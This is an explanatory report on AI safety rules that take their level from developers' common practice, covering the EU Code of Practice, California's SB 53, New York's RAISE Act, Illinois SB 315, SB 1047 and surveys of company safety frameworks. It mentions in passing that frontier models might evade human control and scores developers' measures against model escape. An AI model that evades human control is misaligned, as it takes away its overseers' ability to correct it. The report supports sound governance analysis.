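# AI safety standards based on what developers commonly do

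## What it means to tie a safety standard to common practice

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because such systems could help people make biological or chemical weapons or mount damaging cyberattacks, and might one day evade human control. Several of the resulting rules refer to "industry best practices" or "the state of the art" instead of setting a figure or a test for how much protection is enough. The required level of protection therefore depends, wholly or partly, on what the companies already do. Such a requirement is called a practice-based standard. Anyone who drafts, applies or audits one has to ask whether a company that meets it has done enough to address the risk.

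### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual definition is relative. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of safety practices, counts a highly capable general-purpose model as frontier AI if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead define frontier models as those whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety, but they acknowledge that this definition is not precise enough for regulation. A law needs criteria that companies can check themselves against. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have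 gross annual revenues above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's note.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what safeguards it applies. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the design that the early frameworks shared. The company states in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to develop further or release without extra protection. It commits to adding that protection once a model reaches those capabilities, or to holding off on further development or release if the protection looks insufficient.

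"Standard" has a narrow and a broad meaning. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the narrow one, a technical or operational specification from a standard-setting body such as the International Organization for Standardization, which companies may follow or ignore. Even these voluntary standards can have legal weight. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law behind that standard. Lawyers and auditors use the word more broadly for any level of care that a rule demands, and "practice-based standard" has this broad meaning.

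### Where a requirement takes its level from

Every frontier developer, for example, has to keep its models' weights from being stolen. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Schuett and colleagues note that a thief could get around the developer's protections and exploit the model at a fraction of what it cost to train. Anderljung and colleagues add that theft can happen before release, when the safeguards built for the public product may not exist yet. Few people would dispute that developers should guard their weights, but there is disagreement about how strong the protection should be. A rule can set the required level by looking to other developers, to the developer itself or to a source outside the industry.

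Suppose a clause requires security "consistent with the measures that frontier developers commonly use". To apply it, an auditor must find out what the developer's competitors do, including how many of their employees can reach the weights, whether the weights sit on isolated machines, and how thoroughly they screen staff with access. The developer passes if its own measures match what is common among them. When most competitors tighten their controls, the requirement becomes stricter for everyone and no legislature has to act. The requirement also becomes weaker when most of them relax their controls.

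Suppose the clause instead requires the developer to "carry out the security measures in its published safety framework". The auditor then compares the developer's conduct with its own framework, not with what competitors do. Two developers with equally valuable weights may have to provide very different levels of protection, and either can change its obligations by publishing a new version of its framework, unless the law restricts revisions. Vague wording has much the same effect as a weak promise. Pistillo reports that OpenAI's framework was criticized for vagueness because one of its thresholds for help with weapons depended on "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase that reasonable observers could interpret differently.

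Finally, the clause could set an external benchmark, a level that someone other than the regulated developers fixes without deriving it from their conduct. It might require that the weights withstand a theft attempt by a well-funded criminal group, or that the developer have in place a list of controls that a security agency has drawn up for that threat. The auditor tests the defences against the benchmark, and every developer could fail in the same year, which is practically impossible under a clause about commonly used measures. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues floated a related idea, a government licence to develop frontier models that would depend on sufficient security against theft. Such a licence becomes an external benchmark only once the licensing authority has decided for itself what "sufficient" means.

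Real clauses mix these sources. SB 53 requires a developer to write its own framework and describe in it how it approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", so both the company's own text and its competitors' conduct matter. A regulation is harder to classify when an agency surveys developers and makes their most common security measure the legal minimum. Once the rule is in force, the required level no longer falls when companies do less, which is an improvement over a standard that follows current practice. But the agency still took that level from the industry, so if developers were doing too little when surveyed, the regulation keeps the minimum too low.

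### Why lawmakers refer to common practice

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest case for leaving detail to developers, but they argue for principles rather than common practice. They place requirements on a spectrum from specific rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, to principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." A practice-based standard resembles an instruction they do not discuss, to drive at the speed of the surrounding traffic. An observer can check that fairly easily, but the traffic may not be going at a safe speed. Most of their premises are still useful to a lawmaker considering practice-based wording.

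One reason to tie a safety standard to common practice is that it lets a legislature draw on knowledge it does not have. Schuett and colleagues judged that the expertise needed to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities was mostly inside the companies, which also held proprietary information about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked. A developer's own staff start with an advantage in testing, because a model may have abilities that surface only with the right prompts, tools or additional training, and the best techniques for drawing them out differ from one model to the next. The companies pay better than other research institutions and can give their researchers unrestricted access to models. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a regulator can judge a developer's practice more easily than it can specify one.

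The methods were also immature. In 2024, the same authors wrote that best practices for evaluating dangerous capabilities did not yet exist and that experts disagreed widely about which safeguards suited which capabilities. A detailed rule written under those conditions may force companies to do something useless. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that premature government action could lead to ossification. But immaturity is an awkward argument for practice-based wording, because where no settled practice exists, a duty to follow best practice specifies very little and each developer can use its own judgement.

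Common practice is also evidence of feasibility. If one developer already runs a safeguard, it works at least well enough to operate, and at least one company can afford it. It is therefore hard to accuse a legislator who requires other developers to match it of demanding the impossible. By contrast, the UK government's catalogue included ideas still under discussion alongside practices in use, and cautioned that some of its contents might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. The evidence is weaker when the rule covers smaller firms, since a new entrant may be unable to afford a security programme that a company with billions in revenue can. And if no developer has adopted a measure, that is poor evidence that none could, because cost and competitive pressure explain the absence just as well.

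Wording that refers to practice also goes out of date slowly. For several years developers taught models to refuse harmful requests largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Schuett and colleagues cite research from 2024 suggesting that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A statute that named the older technique would have needed amending, while one that required best practice would have covered the newer method as developers adopted it. They also cite the precedent of American nuclear regulators, who began with detailed rules and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent major accidents and had come to seem overly burdensome. They acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect, because nuclear regulators started out knowing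 more than the industry and AI regulators know less. They expect AI regulation to move the other way, towards specific rules, as practices settle and regulators build capacity.

Schuett and colleagues make close supervision a condition of the freedom they would give developers, so a statute that adopts the industry's practice without the supervision follows only part of their proposal. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, since market pressure will probably lead developers to underinvest in safety. Regulators would therefore have access to company information and the power to correct inadequate practices, independent evaluators would check the companies' claims, and some officials might even work permanently in the developers' offices.

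The case for deferring to common practice is also stronger for some tasks than for others. For capability testing, the authors would keep requirements abstract at every level, down to voluntary standards. They would be more prescriptive about security, because national security experts understand state-backed attackers in ways that many people in the industry do not. They cite guidance from RAND, an American research organisation, as evidence that specialists can already write fairly specific security requirements for AI. Lawmakers therefore have less reason to defer to common practice on the theft of model weights than on almost anything else in a safety framework.

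One objection to standards based on common practice is that if every developer does too little, every developer complies. Comparing a company with its competitors, or with its own promises, does not measure the danger, and the market pressure that Schuett and colleagues describe affects all competitors at once. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes giving federal agencies the authority to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. Even under this proposal, agencies could identify best practices "emerging from industry commitments".

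### How company practice entered the law

The idea that industry practice should grow into law is older than any of the statutes. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described a process in which developers would pilot safety practices with academia and civil society. The pilots could evolve into best practices, then into national and international standards, and eventually form the basis of legal requirements. Researchers, ethicists and consumer representatives would take part, which would give people outside the companies a say in which practices advanced. The group judged self-regulation likely to be insufficient for frontier models and discussed licensing, as well as supervisory authorities with the power to impose penalties.

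Events quickly followed part of that sequence. On 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published its catalogue of nine processes. Six came from voluntary commitments that leading companies had made that July. The government mandated none of the nine and called the companies "best placed to determine their applicability". One of them, responsible capability scaling, was in substance the safety framework. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed commitments under which those without a framework would publish one before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had gained further signatories by February 2025, when that next summit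 met in Paris. Schuett and colleagues suggested that legislation could be at least as specific as the Seoul text, and lawmakers soon adopted its central element, the framework. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asked signatories to adopt a framework with the same core contents, as Pistillo records. California went further with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety; New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. SB 53 succeeded a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, as Goodwin's *California Moves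 to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Davis Wright Tremaine reads SB 53 as its sponsor's retreat from directly mandating how developers operate towards requiring disclosure and reporting.

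## Reading a clause to find whose practice it adopts

Two clauses can both contain the words "best practices" and impose very different duties, because much of the meaning sits in a definition, a recital or a single verb. Four questions help to find it:

1. Whose practice counts?
2. Which part of the range sets the level: what is common, what is best, or the forefront?
3. At what date does the comparison apply: a fixed one, or whenever someone checks compliance?
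4. What must the developer do about that practice: describe it, consider it, meet it or exceed it?

The limit a clause sets depends on whose practice it adopts. Suppose five frontier developers allow 10, 40, 200, 300 and 900 employees to copy their model weights. Common practice, taken as the median, is 200. If the clause counts only the three largest companies, and those are the ones with 10, 40 and 200, the median drops to 40. Best practice among the five is 10. The forefront of technology may be stricter still, if a university laboratory has built hardware that prevents any single employee from copying the weights, even though no developer has installed it. German law has fixed terms for three such levels, but AI legislation has no settled vocabulary, so the same phrase can refer to different levels in different texts.

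Suppose a legislature wrote the middle value into a statute two years ago, when it was 500. Four of the five developers comply today, and their progress since then does not tighten the rule. If the clause had referred to current practice instead, the limit would now be 200.

The duty a clause imposes matters as much as the level. If the clause requires developers to describe how they compare with common practice, the company with 900 people complies by publishing an accurate comparison. If it requires them to consider common practice, that company needs a record showing that its managers looked at the figure and had reasons for departing from it. If it requires them to meet common practice, the company must cut access, and if it requires them to exceed it, the developer at 200 must act as well.

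The answers are rarely all in one sentence. Definitions usually specify whose practice counts and which part of the range applies, while the main verb of the operative provision states the duty. If the text gives no answer, the developer answers first because it writes the compliance documents, though a regulator or court may later correct that answer.

### The EU Code of Practice: what binds and what is voluntary

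Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models. A provider is the company that puts such a model on the EU market. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) lists providers' four duties under the article, which are to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure against digital and physical intrusion. Article 55 itself contains a practice-based term, since evaluations must follow protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it gives little detail on what any of this involves.

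The Code of Practice supplies the detail, and signing it is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and signatories that adhere to it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A provider that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 by other means. Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the severe risks. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators may look for from companies that don't sign, so the chapter's wording can matter to them too.

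### What the Code means by "best practice"

The glossary of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. What counts as best practice therefore changes with opinion in the industry.

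The relevant group is all such providers, whether or not they have signed, so Meta's view counts if Meta provides a model of this kind. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but warned that the number could grow. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. The chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold or otherwise limit the duties to the frontier. If it does not, many companies well behind the frontier will join the group whose acceptance defines best practice, and the standard could fall without any change to the text.

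The definition also depends on what providers accept as best, which may differ from what they do. If every provider agreed that outside evaluators find more of a model's dangerous capabilities than in-house teams do, but none hired them, outside evaluation would still be best practice under the glossary. A method they all used because it was cheap would qualify only if they also regarded it as the best available. A company can therefore do exactly what its competitors do and still fall short of best practice in the Code's sense, which an auditor who surveys only conduct will miss.

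The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The definition isn't tied to any group of companies, so a method from a university or a government institute can set the level before any provider has used it. The definition also doesn't require the method to be affordable, but under one recital, more efficient means count as advancing the state of the art if a provider can demonstrate that they achieve equal or better safety.

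The third term, "appropriate", describes a measure that is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach.

### When the Code requires the state of the art

The glossary seems at first to conflict with the rest of the chapter. It allows an appropriate measure to rest on best practice. But according to the first recital, appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Commitment 1 requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep it at least at that level.

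Sorting the provisions by their wording removes much of the conflict and shows that the chapter is more demanding about how providers measure risk than about how they reduce it. Signatories promise to use at least state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models, modelling and estimating risks, drawing out a model's full capabilities, and testing whether safeguards work. Best practice cannot satisfy those provisions, because the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond it. Commitment 5 requires the safeguards themselves to be appropriate, which includes being robust enough against people who try to get round them. Monitoring after release and the resources a company gives to risk management must also be appropriate.

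A provider might screen conversations for help with biological weapons using a filter that its peers accept as the best available, although a research group has since published a stronger technique. Under Commitment 5, the provider may keep its filter if the filter is suitable and necessary for the purpose and withstands attacks. The first recital makes keeping it harder to justify when the filter cannot conclusively rule out the risk. The provider must also test the filter with attacks that are at least state of the art, however old the filter is.

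The framework itself leaves more room for dispute. A strict reader can argue that a framework is not state of the art if its safeguards are merely best practice, so Commitment 1 raises the standard for everything in the framework. A lenient reader can reply that the framework is a high-level description of processes, that the glossary expressly allows appropriate measures to rest on best practice, and that a recital containing the word "often" cannot override that permission. Another recital gives the strict reading some support, since in it signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

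The lenient reading fits the literal text better, but even under that reading a provider cannot defend a safeguard merely by showing that its peers accept it, because the safeguard must still be suitable and necessary. Measure 10.1 also requires the provider to keep a justification for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request that justification at any time.

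A provider looks to its own policy to determine how much mitigation is necessary. Mitigations have to make the risk "acceptable", and under Measure 4.1 each signatory defines and justifies its own criteria for that, including measurable risk tiers and a safety margin for uncertainty. CSET regards it as critical that providers must set these criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release is near. A signatory can still update its framework as long as it records what changed and why, which weakens the advance commitment. At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the Code requires the signatory itself to assess whether the framework is enough for the risks (adequacy) and whether it has followed the framework (adherence).

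The chapter relies much less on practice for the theft of model weights. A signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must cover insiders and a hostile group that the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months of work, a budget of up to €1 million, and serious attack infrastructure already in place. An appendix lists the controls, including encryption of stored weights, background checks and limits on how many people have direct access. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. In the invented example above, the number of people with access at other companies would not determine whether a signatory complies.

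### Comparisons with other models

The chapter also contains two provisions that compare one model with another. Both reduce a signatory's duties depending on what some developer has already released.

Appendix 2 provides for a "safe reference model". A signatory that wants to release a modest new model can compare it with an older one, and if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a given systemic risk, some duties fall away. The older model has to meet all three of the following conditions:

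1. It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The signatory can see enough of the model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for any other model if the signatory has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
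3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

The first condition admits models from before July 2025 that nobody has assessed under the Code. This gave signatories something to compare with from the first day, but it also made products already on sale a benchmark. For those older models, only the third condition concerns risk, and it requires the signatory to show only that there is no good reason to doubt that the old model was acceptably safe. If an incident or a new evaluation provides such a reason, the model can no longer serve as a reference model. The signatory then has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

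The new model must also meet three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on benchmarks of general capability and of capability relevant to the risk must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known differences, or other reasonable grounds, that indicate a material increase in risk. The signatory must allow a safety margin for gaps in its information and measurement errors, but may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. Appendix 2 has no rule for adding up such gains over a series of releases, so an auditor should compare the latest model with the original reference model as well as with its immediate predecessor.

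A model that passes does not need independent external evaluation for that risk before release, and the signatory does not have to give outside evaluators access to it afterwards. If the model passes for every identified risk, the signatory also does not have to update its report to the AI Office every six months. The signatory must still explain in the report why both sets of conditions hold. The clause uses a single product as the standard, usually the signatory's own, and for an older model the date of that standard is effectively fixed.

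Commitment 6, the security commitment, contains a much shorter comparison. It exempts a model entirely if that model is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available for download. Presumably this is because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, so heavy security would cost money and protect almost nothing.

The exemption has none of the conditions that apply to a safe reference model. The downloadable model need not have passed an assessment, and its developer need not have signed the Code. One company can therefore end the security duty for every weaker model on the market by publishing the weights of a stronger one, even recklessly. Many people would call that realistic, since the capability is already available to everyone. The provision does not specify whether an "inferior" model must be inferior in every respect. A model that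 trails the downloadable one in general ability may be better at a dangerous speciality, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and its weights would then still be worth stealing. An auditor who applies the provision in line with the chapter's stated objective would check the dangerous capabilities separately.

### Whether the Code goes beyond existing practice

Although the chapter has many references to practice, CSET judged when the Code appeared in July 2025 that the chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". CSET cited assessments of frontier companies which found that almost none had defined how much risk they would accept. In another report, fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

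The judgement is plausible for the provisions that require the state of the art, and for those that do not depend on practice, such as the duty to assess four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation). It is based on comparing the text with what companies had reported by mid-2025, before anyone could observe how signatories would apply it. CSET itself identified the Code's two largest concessions to providers: they decide how much risk is acceptable, and they have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only under limited conditions. The limits on publication make it hard for outsiders to see whether companies now do what the text requires.

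### California's SB 53

SB 53 shares some of the Code's vocabulary but imposes a different duty. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

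The sentence requires the developer to describe its approach to incorporating best practices and to comply with the framework it has written. It does not itself require the developer to adopt those practices. A developer that reported reviewing its competitors' security measures and adopting none of them would satisfy the literal terms of the first requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, supports this reading. According to the analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

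The statute's definitions, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, cover terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "large frontier developer" but not "industry-consensus best practices". "Industry" could therefore mean the few companies with the main duties, every AI developer or the wider software business. It is also unclear how much agreement makes a consensus. If four of five developers use a measure but the fifth argues publicly that it does not work, the measure is common but may not be a consensus best practice.

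The legislature gave one example in its findings. It described creating, using and publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily, and complained that not all developers were reporting consistently enough. That finding concerns whether a developer has a framework and publishes it, so it doesn't help someone decide how strong the safeguards inside the framework should be.

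The duty that actually constrains a developer is the duty to comply with its own framework. If a developer writes that no more than 200 employees can copy its weights, it is in breach when 201 can, but if it writes only that it restricts access "as appropriate", a breach is hard to imagine. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, and it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It does not need anyone's approval for the change, so it can lower its own standard as long as it does so openly.

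The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claims to follow its industry's best practices when it knows it does not may therefore break the law, even though the section never required it to follow them. The section mentions best practices once more, in its rules on the transparency report that accompanies a new model. It encourages developers to match or exceed them in their disclosures but expressly does not require it.

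From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend changes to the legislature. These definitions determine which companies the law covers, but the review does not extend to the meaning of best practice.

### The matching clauses in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill that produced it adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer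 handles" the same ten subjects, beginning with standards and "industry consensus best practices".

New York's wording differs from California's. "In detail" gives a regulator grounds to reject a vague description. "Handles" suggests that the developer is doing something about best practices, while "approaches" can cover an intention or a refusal, although a single verb is weak evidence. In both states the duty is to describe. New York's act explicitly sets civil penalties for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may also make rules to implement the act. The powers spelled out in the text concern additional reporting and publication, and only a generous reading would extend them to setting a level of safety.

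The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, returns to California's wording. It requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" incorporating standards and industry-consensus best practices. It also repeats California's provision encouraging, but not requiring, disclosures in line with best practice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty starts a year later, as does a duty to undergo independent audits, which neither of the other states imposes.

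Summaries of these laws can make the duty look stronger than it is. An article on the legal news site Mondaq (2026) says Illinois requires developers to have a framework documenting how they "incorporate" national, international and industry-consensus best practices. The statute requires developers to describe how they approach incorporating them, so anyone who drafts a compliance checklist from the article will look for evidence of adoption that the act does not require.

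Mondaq also reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to align with the requirements of all three states. Other developers have good reason to do the same, since the three states' lists of subjects are nearly identical. Developers' frameworks may come to look alike for that reason, so the resemblance would not by itself show an industry consensus, reached independently, about which safeguards work.

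### The vetoed bill, SB 1047

The reference to practice changed between versions of SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. In the spring of 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that defined "covered guidance" to include guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The definition also included industry best practices, among them safety practices and tests "undertaken by developers of comparable models".

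That phrase was more exact than anything in the statutes that followed. It identified the relevant companies by the models they develop and referred to what those companies do, whereas the EU Code's definition refers to what providers accept as best. Its weakness was that the developer of a model far ahead of all others has no comparable models to learn from, and guidance matters most in that case. That developer would have had to rely on the government guidance in the same definition.

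A later version placed more emphasis on bodies outside the industry. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, developers "shall consider" guidance from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and other reputable standard-setting organisations. A duty to consider guidance is weaker than a duty to follow it, but this one required some evidence of deliberation and directed developers to sources that their competitors did not control.

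Like the later SB 53, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers to publish a safety protocol of their own and follow it. It would have gone further than SB 53 by giving the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol and prohibiting certain uses and releases of a model outright. On his California State Senate page about the bill, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, called for companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent serious harm. That is a standard of conduct, and a developer cannot meet it merely by describing what it does. SB 53 kept the published protocol, calling it a framework, and left out the prohibition.

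### The answers side by side

The table gives the four answers for each instrument. The EU Code has several rows because its provisions differ so much.

| Provision | Whose practice | Part of the range | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety framework and methods of risk assessment | Anyone at the forefront of research, governance or technology | Forefront | Moving | Meet or exceed |
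| EU Code, safety mitigations ("appropriate") | Providers of models with systemic risk, or the wider forefront | Best practice, forefront or beyond | Moving | Use what is suitable and necessary to make the risk acceptable under the signatory's own criteria |
| EU Code, safe reference model | Usually the signatory itself, through an earlier model | One model that meets three conditions | Fixed for models marketed before the Code, otherwise moving | Show similar or lower risk, in return for lighter duties |
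| EU Code, Commitment 6 exemption | Any developer that publishes its weights | Any more capable downloadable model | Moving | None on security, if the signatory's model is weaker |
| SB 53 (California) | "Industry", undefined, and the developer itself | "Consensus best practices", undefined | Moving, with a yearly review of the framework | Describe the approach to best practices; comply with own framework |
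| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" best practices; comply with own framework |
| SB 315 (Illinois, framework duty from 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| SB 1047, spring 2024 definition | Developers of comparable models, alongside government guidance | Best practices, including measures in use | Moving | None in the definition itself |
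| SB 1047, later version | Government and standard-setting bodies, and the developer itself | Their guidance | Moving | Consider the guidance; follow own protocol |

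## Establishing what developers commonly do

To apply a clause that adopts developers' common practice, an auditor must decide which companies count, gather evidence about each one, separate what they promise from what they do, and choose a statistic to represent the group. Any of these choices can change whether a particular developer complies. It is best to write them down before counting, because someone who has already seen the results can pick the group or statistic that gives the answer they want.

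### Which companies to count

The group of developers is usually small. The EU Code's drafters assumed 5 to 15 companies, and the published evidence covers twelve. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which it has updated since. As of the December 2025 version, twenty companies had made the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

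Most of these companies do not build the most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as leaders in model capability. It also notes that Mistral AI and Zhipu AI had promised frameworks but not published them, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. A survey of published frameworks therefore leaves out companies that disclose very little, so its results probably overstate what the wider group of developers has committed to.

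### What the surveys found

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave equal weight to four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% if it covers the subject moderately but with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers made the initial assessments, and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

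Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure companies against practices in other dangerous industries, so a low score doesn't mean a company is behind its competitors. A composite of the highest score any company earned on each criterion is more useful for a practice-based clause. This composite is 51% in the main results, 54% in the abstract and 52% in the appendix. A company at the median could nearly triple its score just by copying provisions that others have already published, although the researchers caution that what works for one company may not work for another.

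In governance, the composite reaches 75% against a median of 20%, so most companies would have to improve a lot to meet a clause requiring the best existing practice. In risk analysis, it reaches only 28%, so the same clause would set a low standard. The frameworks barely cover some subjects. No company scored above 10% on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against a model escaping human control was 6%.

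METR recorded only whether each framework contains a given element. All twelve contain safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a policy on updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven describe how the company will draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. The two surveys agree closely on that last element, since the same seven companies scored above zero on the matching criterion used by Stelling and colleagues.

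METR and Stelling and colleagues agree much less on other elements. METR credits nine frameworks with stating when or how often the company will test its models, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule and gave all three companies 0%. METR's table lists "accountability" for every framework, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve 0% for having internal auditors examine AI risk. More companies seem to follow a practice when it is described more generally. An auditor who wants to call a measure common should define it precisely enough that two people reading the same framework would record the same answer.

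*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the frameworks with international risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. It found that the frameworks are more specific about frontier AI than the standards, but often omit why a company chose a particular threshold and how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. This fits the low scores for risk analysis, but the overlap between the two papers weakens the corroboration. They share contributors from SaferAI, one of whom was the lead author of the work that supplied the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third in the scores.

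METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does not belong in any count of developers' frameworks, because METR wrote it for a hypothetical company. It draws mainly on the EU Code. The November 2025 version marks which passages derive from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither, so it can serve as a checklist of what a framework under the Code has to cover. METR does not believe the example is state of the art. METR released it into the public domain, so any company can copy the wording. If several did, a later survey would find more agreement among frameworks even if no company had changed how it treats its models.

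### Why "common" is unstable in a small group

There are so few frontier developers that one company's decision can change the standard considerably, whereas it would barely affect what is common in a trade with thousands of firms. Ziosi and colleagues chose five companies because their frameworks were among the most established. Their list matches the five capability leaders named above, except that it has Microsoft instead of xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 49% and xAI 0% on measures to protect model weights. The median of the five is 25% with xAI in the group and 40% with Microsoft. Both lists are reasonable, but a company that scored 30% would be above common practice on the list with xAI and below it on the list with Microsoft.

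Revisions have a similar effect. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to having outside teams test its safeguards. The August version said only that xAI may give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that would oversee it, while its third framework referred to an "appropriate governance function". In February 2026, after the scoring had ended, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published a lengthy explanation. Anthropic is one of the eight companies that METR lists as having conditions for halting development. If its new policy no longer qualifies, the count falls to seven of twelve, and a similar revision by another company would reduce it to six, which is not a majority.

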